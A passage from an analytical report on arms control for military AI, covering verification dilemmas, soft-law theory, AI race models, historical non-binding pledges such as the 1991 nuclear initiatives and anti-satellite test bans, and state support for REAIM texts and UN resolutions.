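Reputation might make up for a weak response by the victim, since other states could also distrust the cheater. Downs and Jones call reputation the "linchpin" of the dominant theory of cooperation without a central enforcer. But a violation that nobody notices does not damage a state's reputation. Aumann's objection applies even to the offer to start cooperating because, as Farrell and Rabin point out, each side would like the other to hold back for at least one round, whether or not it plans to hold back itself.

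### Inspection that reveals too much

States could raise q by letting each other inspect. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, modelled a deal between one state that might arm and another that monitors it. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. A deal is possible if, and only if, some level of inspection meets both conditions.

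In this model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, rivals could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would face the same response, at the same time, as if it had armed without a deal. Neither side would therefore be militarily worse off for making a deal, and both would save the cost of arming. This implies that distrust alone cannot explain why arms control is rare. The harder problem is that inspectors also learn other things that a rival could use. For example, Iraq obstructed inspections even after it had suspended its weapons programmes, because visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces could have helped the United States overthrow the regime.

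Suppose an agreement on AI targeting software could allow four levels of access. In this invented example, the chance of detecting cheating, q, is 0.03 with published policies, 0.10 with a guided tour of a command post, 0.40 with logs of every recommendation and decision, and 0.90 with the source code. At d = 0.8, the logs would be enough. But a rival might also learn from the logs that the software fails in fog, and could then attack in fog. If a government refuses to share anything more revealing than the tour, the deal fails, even if that government never intended to cheat.

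The required level of monitoring depends on what states try to limit. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar importance, because warships are large and look different from civilian vessels. A cap of 100 weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, since a few hidden weapons matter less when both sides already have 100. They also suggest three things that could ease the problem:

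- An outside inspector could report only whether a state was complying. Both sides would have to trust it, and to believe that the other's spies had not infiltrated it.
- Better sensors could let states monitor each other without any access. Satellites did this for some Cold War agreements.
- Open societies are easier to observe from outside and have less to fear from inspectors, so they should find agreements with each other easier.

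According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), political uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Agreements failed for almost every technology that was widely used and whose military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". They expect AI to fall into it because military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, and inspecting one system could expose the many other weapons and products that will use the same methods.

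They advise managing behaviour that has visible effects, rather than capabilities, and concede that other states could respond only after the damage was done. A rival would notice an attack on its satellites, but most of the measures in the military declarations, such as operator training and legal review, take place inside a ministry and are about as hard to observe as the software.

### Why governments choose weak promises

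Weak promises have advantages for the governments that make them. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, argues that treaties are useful because they stake a country's reputation on compliance, and that governments choose informal agreements when they want to avoid that. Informal agreements also let governments skip ratification, act quickly and quietly, and change or renounce the agreement later. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, add that softer commitments are easier to reach, intrude less on sovereignty, help governments deal with uncertainty, and make it easier for states with different interests to compromise.

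Most of this fits military AI well, except the quietness, since summit declarations are public. A government that doesn't know what AI will do in five years has good reason to avoid a rigid rule. But a promise chosen because it is easy to abandon is poor evidence that a government will hold back, so the features that attract signatories also make their signatures less reassuring to rivals.

Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, offer a less obvious reason. When a court makes one company pay another, the money changes hands and nothing is lost overall. When a state retaliates against another, both usually lose. States might therefore prefer a softer agreement even if it leads to more violations. For example:

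| | Treaty | Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a violation each year | 10% | 20% |
| Harm done by a violation | 10 | 10 |
| Joint cost of the response | 40 | 5 |
| Expected joint loss each year | 5 | 3 |

The declaration is the better choice here, although states violate it twice as often. If each violation did 100 points of harm instead of 10, the treaty would be better, with an expected loss of 14 compared with 21 under the declaration. So the theory gives a sensible case for soft law on minor matters, but a weak one where a single violation could be catastrophic.

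Guzman and Meyer also argue that soft law lets some states prompt others to update a rule without formally renegotiating it, often by departing from it. That could help when technology changes fast, though the state that departs may just want an advantage. They think soft law works most easily where states need only settle on a common rule. If two navies agree on a radio signal that means "this drone is malfunctioning", neither gains by using a different one, so no one has to enforce the agreement.

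A high rate of compliance with a declaration would not show that it had restrained anyone. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that states generally comply with international agreements, often with little enforcement, but argued that this is often because the agreements require little more than states would have done anyway. This is a selection problem. States choose which agreements to make, so their compliance with easy rules does not show that demanding rules would be followed without enforcement.

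Suppose ten armies agree to test each new AI system for at least 30 days, and nine of them already test for 40. Compliance is at least 90% from the first day, but at most one army has changed its behaviour. If the rule were 90 days and only five armies obeyed it, compliance would be 50%, but those five would have more than doubled their testing time. Downs and colleagues use the term "depth" for the amount of change an agreement requires. The depth of a declaration on AI is hard to measure because armies rarely publish what they were doing before they endorsed it.

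### Races in which safety costs time

In the games so far, a state either arms or holds back. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, each choosing how much safety to give up for speed. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winning team's AI is safe with a probability equal to its chosen level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its "enmity" towards the rival.

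If two teams know each other's capability, their enmity is 0.5 and one leads by 0.1, the leader will choose a safety level of 0.2, leaving an 80% chance of disaster. When the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win by choosing a level just below s − 0.1. Winning this way is worth about s − 0.1 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth 0.5s. The follower will let the leader win only if 0.5s is at least s − 0.1, which means that s can be at most 0.2. With a lead of 0.3, safety could rise to 0.6. In general, the highest safety level a leader can choose without being undercut is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

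The same arithmetic shows what can happen when one racer stays outside an agreement. In this example, A's capability is 0.9, B's is 0.8 and C's is 0.6, and enmity is still 0.5.

- With no agreement, B is close behind A, so A can afford a safety level of only 0.2. The chance of disaster is 80%.
- If A and B agree not to undercut each other, only C is a threat. A can raise its safety to 0.6, which halves the chance of disaster to 40%.
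- If A and B promise a safety level of 0.7 whatever C does, C wins with a level just below 0.4. The chance of disaster is about 60%, and the state that refused to sign has won the race.

A partial agreement can therefore help a lot if the members' lead over the outsider is large enough for the safety they promise. If the outsider is ahead, an agreement among the others does little to slow it. The members also have to keep the agreement. In the second case, B could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.5. That would be worth about 0.5 to B, compared with 0.3 if it let A win, so A still needs some way to detect cheating by B.

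Armstrong and colleagues also found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger. Information about capabilities can too, because a team that knows a rival is close has more reason to take risks. This complicates proposals to build confidence through openness, and suggests that states should be more willing to share details of their safeguards than of their progress.

*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studied how safe and unsafe strategies spread among competing developers. If the race can be won quickly, developers who ignore safety tend to win, which harms society. But individual and collective interests conflict only for some combinations of risk and speed, and regulation may not help in other cases. When the race is long, society can even be better off if developers take more risks.

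These models describe a race with one large prize. They may fit competition to build an AI that would transform military power, but they fit most military procurement poorly. An army with the second-best drone software still has useful drones and can improve them next year, so it has less reason to skip tests.

### Whether talk of a race weakens agreements

Governments act on the game they think they are playing, so a state with assurance-game preferences may behave as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma if its leaders constantly hear that rivals will never hold back. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that talk of an AI race has had this effect since 2022. Once officials treat leadership in AI as a matter of national survival, ordinary questions about regulation become tests of patriotism. This discourages strict rules at home and reduces international cooperation to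 "toothless statements of principle".

Abiri's evidence is mostly about domestic policy. In the United States, Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI and Google used the rivalry to argue against a patchwork of state laws. Abiri admits that the evidence from China is more circumstantial. Regulators there dropped a general licensing requirement from their 2023 rules on generative AI, but kept security assessments and strict content controls.

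According to Abiri, deregulating to win the race makes sense only if it produces a lasting lead, if regulation slows innovation, and if the extra speed makes a country safer. Abiri rejects all three premises, the first because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A country that deregulated would therefore give up lasting protection for a brief advantage. A hawk could draw the opposite conclusion from the same figures, since a country whose lead lasts only months could lose it by pausing for a few months. Which conclusion is right depends on whether a short lead is worth much, which is disputed.

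Vaynman and Volpe offer the best reply to Abiri's claim about international agreements, although they were not writing about Abiri. If states cannot verify limits on military AI without exposing their secrets, those limits will be weak whatever politicians say. Officials may also speak of a race because they have noticed a real one. The timing gives this reply some support, since the CCW's guiding principles were already vague in 2019, three years before the period Abiri describes.

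The difficulty of verification explains well why agreements set no ceilings on AI weapons, since a state would be foolish to accept one without knowing whether its rival was complying. But it does little to explain weak commitments on testing and training, which serve a state's own interests and so need less verification. Abiri's account fits better where governments resist firm rules on testing and training by arguing that they would lose a race.

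## Earlier non-binding arms agreements and what followed them

Vaynman and Volpe argue that states avoid limits they cannot verify without exposing secrets. If so, informal promises should work best where no inspection is needed, either because breaches are visible from outside or because states have little desire to commit them. Since 1987, governments have made informal promises about short-range nuclear weapons, missile exports, hacking and anti-satellite tests, and the results provide a rough test of this expectation. The binding Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a useful comparison.

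### The 1991 pledges on short-range nuclear weapons

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, such as artillery shells, and take tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev promised much the same for the Soviet Union, and in January 1992 Boris Yeltsin repeated and slightly extended the promise for Russia. These statements, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, had no legal force and included no inspections or exchange of data. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, by Sokov and Potter, reports that Gorbachev also proposed a binding, verifiable treaty, but the United States was not prepared to negotiate one.

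Corin, in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, reports estimates by the Princeton researcher Joshua Handler that the American tactical nuclear arsenal fell by 77%, from 7,165 weapons in 1991 to 1,670 in 2001. The Soviet arsenal had been between 15,000 and 21,700 weapons, and Russia had 3,590 left in 2001, a fall of 76% to 83%. The total American nuclear stockpile fell from 21,392 in 1990 to 10,979 in 1994, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* (2017). Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, found no other period in which the United States cut so many weapons so quickly.

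Nobody outside the two governments could check most of this. Corin puts the total withdrawn from service at perhaps 17,000, while Sokov and Potter put the reduction at 25,000 or more, a difference larger than the whole American tactical arsenal of 1991. The two sides also meant different things by "central storage". The Americans meant sites far from the bases that held the missiles and aircraft, while the Russians meant any site run by the defence ministry's nuclear department, including some at naval bases next to the ships.

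In 2004 Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by the initiatives and called them a gesture of goodwill. But Sokov and Potter think Russia probably finished the promised cuts two or three years later. In 2018 the Russian foreign ministry said the initiatives "remain fully relevant for us today". Russia's view of its commitment changed at least twice while it kept taking warheads out of service, which suggests that something other than the commitment was driving the cuts.

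There is good evidence that both governments had their own reasons to give up these weapons. A study by the American Joint Staff had already recommended scrapping nuclear artillery shells because they were expensive and unreliable, and because more accurate conventional weapons had largely replaced them. Alexei Arbatov, a member of the Russian parliament, said in 1999 that Russia would have declared its own weapons obsolete and dismantled them anyway. Both governments also feared losing control of Soviet warheads after the failed coup of August 1991, and the Soviet army had started withdrawing them from most of the republics before Bush's speech.

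On the other hand, obsolete weapons can stay in service for years if a ministry official defends them. The Pentagon's civilian policy staff, under Paul Wolfowitz, had strongly opposed the Joint Staff's recommendation. Bush asked for new proposals in early September and announced the result three weeks later. The pledges probably brought forward cuts that both armed forces could accept, and let each side make them knowing the other was doing the same.

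Some of this restraint has since weakened. The US Navy withdrew its nuclear cruise missiles by mid-1992 and finished retiring them in 2013, but Congress has ordered a new one to enter service by September 2034, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear-Armed Sea-Launched Cruise Missile (SLCM-N)* (2025). Russia has moved some weapons back to Belarus ("several dozen", according to the Belarusian president), and *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes a storage site there that appears almost finished. But Russia's stock of short-range warheads has not rebounded. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026) gives an American commander's figure of up to 2,000 and an outside estimate of 1,477, and quotes the State Department as seeing no sign of a large-scale increase.

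### Missile exports and launch notices

The Missile Technology Control Regime began in 1987 as an understanding among seven industrialised countries about which exports they would refuse. By default, members are to deny any export of a missile or drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and they do not export factories for making one. Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, explains that negotiators chose 500 kilograms because it is about the mass of a crude nuclear warhead, and 300 kilometres because it is the strategic distance in the smallest regions where they thought nuclear war likely. The regime now has 35 members, including Russia and India but not China.

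Unlike the declarations on military AI, this limits acquisition, but only by other countries. The major nuclear powers kept their own missiles when they joined, as did India in 2016. Such states therefore give up little by joining except some export sales.

Spector credits diplomacy based on the regime with helping to end a joint Argentine, Egyptian and Iraqi missile project, two Brazilian programmes and a South African one, but concedes that outside events helped in nearly every case, as the Soviet Union collapsed, governments changed and several countries wanted better relations with the West. An earlier article for the Arms Control Association covered much the same list and called the achievements "minimal at best". The two assessments agree on which programmes ended but not on why. Meanwhile, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and India, none of them members at the time, expanded their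 missile forces.

In 1992, 1994, 1998 and 2000, China pledged to stop missile exports, but Chinese firms kept supplying missile technology to Iran, Pakistan and others. American officials have mostly blamed weak enforcement inside China rather than deliberate policy.

Statistical work makes it possible to compare countries that bought missiles with countries that didn't, which a list of cancelled programmes doesn't allow. Barkley (2008), in *Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, used data on 119 countries from 1967 to 1997. A country was more likely to acquire ballistic missiles the more of its neighbours had them. Norms arising from the regime lowered the probability, but not by enough to offset a country's decision to arm in response to its neighbours. As an invented example, a norm might cut a country's chance of buying missiles in a given year from 4% to 3%, which matters over a few decades.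 If a neighbour then buys missiles and this raises the chance to 10%, the norm has slowed the spread of missiles in general without stopping the arms race between the two countries.

Early, Fahrenkopf and colleagues (2022), in *Climbing the Ladder*, found that among states with land-attack cruise missiles between 1991 and 2015, members of the regime had more sophisticated ones. Membership may have made the technology easier to trade, or technically advanced states may have been more likely to join. Either way, there is little sign of restraint among members. Mistry, in *Beyond the MTCR*, concludes that the regime may temporarily weaken a state's determination to build missiles but cannot prevent a determined state from eventually building them, which is consistent with both statistical studies.

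The regime came under strain once restraint began to cost its members money. Large armed drones count as missiles under its rules, and by the late 2010s many countries wanted to buy them. In 2020 the United States began treating drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres per hour as less sensitive items, which removed the strong presumption against selling them. In September 2025 it went further and began to review drone exports much as it reviews sales of fighter aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. Reuters, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, expected the change to open the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones. The United States could loosen its controls by reinterpreting the rules, without having to leave the regime or renegotiate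 it.

The Hague Code of Conduct of 2002 asks states to describe their missile policies once a year and to announce launches in advance, so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack. According to nonproliferation.eu's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*, the code has 145 subscribers but sets no deadline for the notices and does not firmly define which missiles they should cover. China has not subscribed. In August 2026, the United States and forty other countries complained that recent missile tests in the Pacific had not followed the usual practice (Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, *Joint statement on notifications of ballistic missile launches*).

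If a state fails to announce a launch, others can easily tell, because satellites and radars detect it. But the code does not limit how many missiles a state may have. It is also hard to say how much the code adds between the United States and Russia, the two largest nuclear powers, because they have notified each other of launches under a separate agreement since 1988.

### Commercial hacking and attacks on infrastructure

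In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage, so whether a theft violated it depended on the theft's purpose, which is difficult to prove. An investigator who finds stolen turbine designs on a foreign server can't easily tell whether an air force or a manufacturer wanted them.

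*Red Line Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, reported that successful intrusions by 72 groups the company believed to be based in China had fallen by about 90% in two years. The decline began in the middle of 2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. In May 2014 American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption in them, which would have hurt officers who stole secrets for private gain. The American government was threatening sanctions in the weeks before the summit, so even a fall caused by the agreement would partly have been a response to that threat.

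Some of the fall may not have been real. FireEye could count only the intrusions it found, so its count would also have fallen if hackers had become harder to detect. This is plausible because responsibility for much of the hacking was passing from the army to China's civilian intelligence service, whose hackers were generally better at hiding. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported intrusions at American technology and drug companies starting the day after the agreement.

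By 2018 American officials were publicly accusing China of breaking its pledge, and that December prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long campaign of theft from companies that manage other firms' computer systems. Some analysts blame the renewed theft on the trade war that began that year, since a government facing new tariffs had less reason to protect the relationship. Others think the theft never stopped and the hackers had merely become more careful. The evidence doesn't settle whether the pledge held for perhaps two years while both sides valued good relations, as the theory of repeated games would predict, or hardly held at all.

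A wider set of promises did worse. In July 2015 experts from 20 governments, including those of China, Russia and the United States, agreed on 11 voluntary norms at the United Nations. One was that states should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure in breach of their obligations under international law. That December hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Naming the people responsible for a breach can take years, and American prosecutors did not charge Russian military intelligence officers over that attack and others until 2020. Neither the norms nor the Obama–Xi pledge restricted which hacking tools a state could build.

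### Destructive anti-satellite tests

On 15 November 2021 Russia fired a missile at one of its own old satellites and broke it into more than 1,500 pieces large enough to track. The crew of the International Space Station, two of them Russian, had to shelter. In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out such destructive tests, and roughly three dozen other countries had done the same by the end of 2023. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to make this promise. China and Russia voted against, and India abstained.

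Only four countries have destroyed a satellite with a missile launched from Earth: the United States, China, India and Russia. Of these, only the United States has made the pledge. Nearly all the other countries that made it gave up something they had never done and had no plans to do. The United States also gave up little, because it had shown in 2008 that its ship-based interceptors could hit a satellite, and the pledge let it keep them.

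A breach would be impossible to hide, though, because radars in several countries would follow the debris within hours, and some of it could stay in orbit for decades. A state that ran such a test would also endanger its own satellites. The promise is therefore about as easy to verify as an arms control promise can be, and it requires governments to give up so little that most should want to keep it.

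No state is known to have carried out such a test in the three years after the American pledge. This is weak evidence that the pledge worked, because these tests were already rare. There were four between January 2007 and April 2022, or about one every four years. If tests happened at random at that rate, there would be a 45% chance of seeing none in any three-year period, even without a pledge. It will take many more years without a test to show an effect.

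The pledge also does not cover most of the competition in space. States may still build anti-satellite missiles, test them against empty points in space, jam signals or send one satellite to attack another. In 2024 American officials said Russia was planning a satellite armed with a nuclear weapon. Putting one in orbit would breach the binding Outer Space Treaty of 1967, but it would not breach the pledge even if Russia had joined.

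### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they could barely afford. Britain was deep in debt, the US Congress was reluctant to pay for more ships, and Japan was spending about a third of its national budget on its navy. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 by proposing that the three navies scrap 66 ships, finished or under construction, totaling nearly 1.9 million tons.

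The treaty that followed in February 1922 did limit acquisition. It capped the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers at 525,000 each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan and 175,000 each for France and Italy. It also stopped most new construction for ten years. The parties hardly needed inspectors to check compliance, and the treaty provided none. A battleship took several years to build in a shipyard that foreign naval attachés could often see from the road, and the parties had to tell each other when they started a replacement. The limit held for as long as the treaty did, and neither the United States nor Japan laid down a new battleship until 1937.

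Navies then competed in building the types of ship whose numbers the 1922 treaty did not limit. They could build any number of cruisers of up to 10,000 tons with guns of up to eight inches, and admirals treated those limits as targets. By 1930 the three largest navies had built or planned so many of these heavy cruisers that they needed a second treaty, which set caps of 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. The 1922 treaty also allowed the parties to turn some half-built battlecruisers and battleships into aircraft carriers. Two that Japan converted, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

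Japan and Italy also cheated where rivals could not easily check. Some of their cruisers were well over the weight limit, because foreign observers could count cruisers in a harbour but could not weigh them. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave, and the limits ended on schedule in 1936. Legal force did not keep Japan in the treaty, but it did give the other navies two years' warning. Russia in 2004 and the United States, when it reinterpreted the missile rules, did not have to give such warning.

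The cost of battleships explains part of the result, as it does with nuclear artillery in 1991. But the three navies had kept building despite the cost, each because the others were building. Their governments seem to have wanted to stop, but none would risk stopping alone. And unlike nuclear artillery shells, battleships were the weapons most admirals of the time expected to decide a war.

### How military AI compares

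The entries below are judgements, and some of them are debatable. "Rivals" means the states whose competition the agreement would have to affect.

| Agreement | Did the rivals take part? | Could others see a breach? | Did the parties already want to stop? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (1991–92) | Yes, both | Poorly. No data or inspections | Largely | Cuts of about three-quarters or more in ten years, with partial reversal later |
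| Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) | Most suppliers. North Korea never did, and China only promised to follow the rules | Sometimes, often years later | Members wanted others to stop | Slower spread, but neighbours still armed against each other |
| Hague Code of Conduct (2002) | The United States, Russia and India, but not China | Yes, for launches | No, and it did not ask them to | Many notices, no limit on missiles |
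| Obama–Xi pledge (2015) | Yes, both | Poorly, and purpose was hard to prove | The United States did. China is unclear | Fewer detected intrusions, then a return |
| UN cyber norms (2015) | Yes | Slowly | No | Attacks on infrastructure continued |
| Anti-satellite test pledges (2022) | One of four | Yes, within hours | Nearly all who pledged | No known tests in three years, which may be chance |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922, binding) | Yes, all five naval powers | Yes for numbers, less so for weight | Partly, because of cost | Battleship building mostly stopped, and cruiser building grew |
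| Declarations on military AI (since 2019) | All three largest powers only on the 2019 CCW principles | Rarely | No, except perhaps on nuclear launch | – |

Military AI does badly on all three questions, and probably worst on visibility. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that checks on nuclear weapons depend on physical measurements that experts on both sides can repeat. Under a 1987 treaty, for example, inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No comparable instrument exists for a targeting program. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models cannot yet produce evidence that all experts, let alone two hostile armies, would accept.

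Governments ran the battleship and warhead programmes and could end them by order, whereas private companies lead AI development and sell much of the same technology to civilians. A government that wanted to stop development would have to restrain these companies as well as its army. China's record on missile exports suggests that this is difficult even for a state with extensive control over its companies.

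There is no sign that any major army wants to give up AI the way the Joint Staff wanted to give up nuclear artillery. The nearest equivalent is the promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch, since few leaders would want to hand that decision to a machine. Like the anti-satellite pledge, this promise requires states to give up little, but a breach would leave no debris to reveal it. The UN cyber norms are perhaps the closest match for the AI declarations as a whole. They too had the main rivals' support on paper, covered software that states keep secret, and restricted conduct without restricting what anyone could build.

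### Two readings of the record

On the hopeful reading, informal pledges have restrained rivals faster than treaties could. Gorbachev answered Bush's pledge in eight days. START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that the two presidents had signed in July 1991, took nine years to negotiate and did not enter into force until December 1994. By then Russia had long since withdrawn its tactical weapons from the other former Soviet republics. If Bush had insisted on a treaty, those weapons might have been scattered among several new states before anyone ratified it.

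People who hold this view can also accept that both sides wanted the cuts, because in an assurance game a pledge can matter precisely when both would like to stop. Bush's announcement committed the United States to act whether or not Moscow replied, and it gave up weapons that his civilian advisers had been defending. That made it a greater sacrifice than a summit declaration, and more believable.

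On a sceptical reading, informal pledges held only where states gave up little by keeping them or where breaches were easy to see. Nuclear artillery was obsolete, most states had no anti-satellite missiles to test, and missile exporters were restraining their customers. The pledge on commercial hacking, which required a real sacrifice and was hard to check, seems to have lasted two years at most. Drone exports are especially strong evidence for this reading because they involve one country and one rule. When restraint came to require more sacrifice, the United States loosened the rule, and five years later it loosened it again.

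The sceptical reading fits more of the cases, but it relies on a flexible test of whether a promise required little sacrifice or was easy to check. Almost any promise that was kept will seem to have required little sacrifice in hindsight, yet in August 1991 the Pentagon's policy staff did not think that giving up nuclear artillery was a small sacrifice. A promise that required a large sacrifice, was hard to check and was still kept by rivals for many years would really count against the sceptics, but none of these agreements is an example. The hopeful reading is still right about speed, because parallel announcements could end a military use of AI much faster than negotiations in Geneva if rival armies ever came to dislike it.

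Seven agreements chosen for a comparison cannot establish either reading. Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers, so even if every agreement had a different combination, seven combinations would have one example each and the eighth would have none. The end of the Cold War also helps explain both the nuclear cuts of 1991 and the end of many missile programmes soon afterwards, so those cases are closer to one piece of evidence than two. The agreements are well known partly because something happened, and historians rarely write about pledges that two governments discussed and dropped, or made and forgot.

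The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is binding but has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme while belonging to it. Using this case instead of the Washington treaty would suggest that visibility matters far more than legal force. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues expect that military AI could end up like that convention, with voluntary reports that nobody checks.

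Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. This shows that states often accept limits without a way to check them, so the AI declarations are less unusual than they look. The study recorded the agreements' terms, but not whether the parties kept to them or would have armed more without them. Of the evidence here, only the missile studies compare many countries, and Barkley's data end in 1997, before China published its export controls and the trade in armed drones began.

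## Who endorsed the military texts, who refused and how states voted

### Support for the REAIM texts

Each new REAIM text has been more detailed than the last, and a smaller share of the states at the summit has endorsed it on the day.

| Text | Endorsed at the summit | States attending | Share | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action (February 2023) | 60 | About 80 | 75% | Yes | Yes |
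| Blueprint for Action (September 2024) | 61 | 96 | 64% | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action (February 2026) | 35 | 85 | 41% | No | No |

Courthouse News reported that 60 countries had joined in 2023 and that 20 others at the summit had not. Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) gives the South Korean foreign ministry's count of 61 endorsements in 2024. The attendance figure comes from Lee's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in the military*.

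Other counts for 2023 differ slightly. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* gave 57 states a month later, RSIS more than 50, and South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* more than 60. Part of the gap may be due to definitions, since the official Dutch list is headed *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* and some people may have counted only the states. Dawn wrongly reported that China had endorsed neither of the earlier texts. China endorsed the Call to Action, as did every other permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia.

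Support for the 2026 text grew after the summit, reaching 40 states by 26 February, and the Spanish government later listed 45. Even if all the states that endorsed it after the summit had been in A Coruña, the 45 would be only 53% of those attending.

Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions fears in the weeks before the summit that the United States might annex Greenland. Horowitz and Kahn add in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, written that February, that a government unsure of its relations with Washington finds it hard to sign principles that Washington might oppose.

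The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs list gives this some support. It includes 24 of NATO's 32 members. The missing members are the United States, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland and Slovakia, and several of the European ones depend heavily on American protection against Russia. But all the missing European members except Montenegro had recently co-sponsored a UN resolution on military AI that the United States voted against in December 2025, so they were not simply avoiding disagreement with Washington. The Greenland dispute may have made them more cautious in the meantime, and they may also have disliked the text itself. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

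Many governments outside Europe may have had no firm view. When the UN secretary-general asked for opinions on military AI for a 2025 report, 31 states replied, while 73 had replied to a similar request on autonomous weapons a year earlier.

### The Political Declaration

The US-led Political Declaration gained support quickly at first, from 32 states on 1 November 2023 to 45 later that month, according to the South China Morning Post. The State Department's list had reached 58 by late November 2024. China has never endorsed the declaration, although some websites list it as a supporter. These sites have probably confused the declaration with the Call to Action, which dates from the same summit as the declaration's first version.

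The declaration now seems to be dormant in Washington. Horowitz and Kahn describe its programme of helping other armed forces build expertise as work "previously done", and suggest that REAIM take some of it over. (Horowitz worked on military AI policy at the Pentagon when the United States launched the declaration.)

### Votes at the United Nations

Support looks much stronger at the UN General Assembly. Its resolutions on these subjects do not bind states. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on them before the full Assembly does.

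| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Military AI, Assembly, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Autonomous weapons, First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

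The United States voted for the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons and Israel abstained, but both opposed the 2025 resolution. Bruun and colleagues attribute the change mainly to the new administration in Washington, greater international tension and objections to the text. American military technology cannot have changed enough in one year to explain the American shift.

Some governments voted differently on autonomous weapons and military AI. China, Poland and Türkiye abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution in December 2025, but none of them abstained on or voted against the military AI resolution, which Poland and Türkiye co-sponsored. The military AI resolution led only to three days of informal discussion in Geneva, while the one on autonomous weapons urged CCW states to finish the elements of a possible instrument "with a view to future negotiations", which could end in a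 treaty.

These majorities are less impressive than they look, because a government gave up little by voting yes. Even in October 2026 the First Committee asked for negotiations only on "an instrument", a word that covers a treaty and a voluntary code equally well. Counts of support fall as the question becomes more specific:

- 163 states voted in October 2026 for negotiations on an instrument of some kind.
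- 130 have at some time expressed general support for a legally binding one, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group monitors governments' positions for the campaign Stop Killer Robots.
- 98 supported a binding instrument, or were open to negotiating one, halfway through the CCW conference in November 2026. Jurist gives that description of the campaign's count. The campaign's own headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, leaves out the states that were merely open to it.
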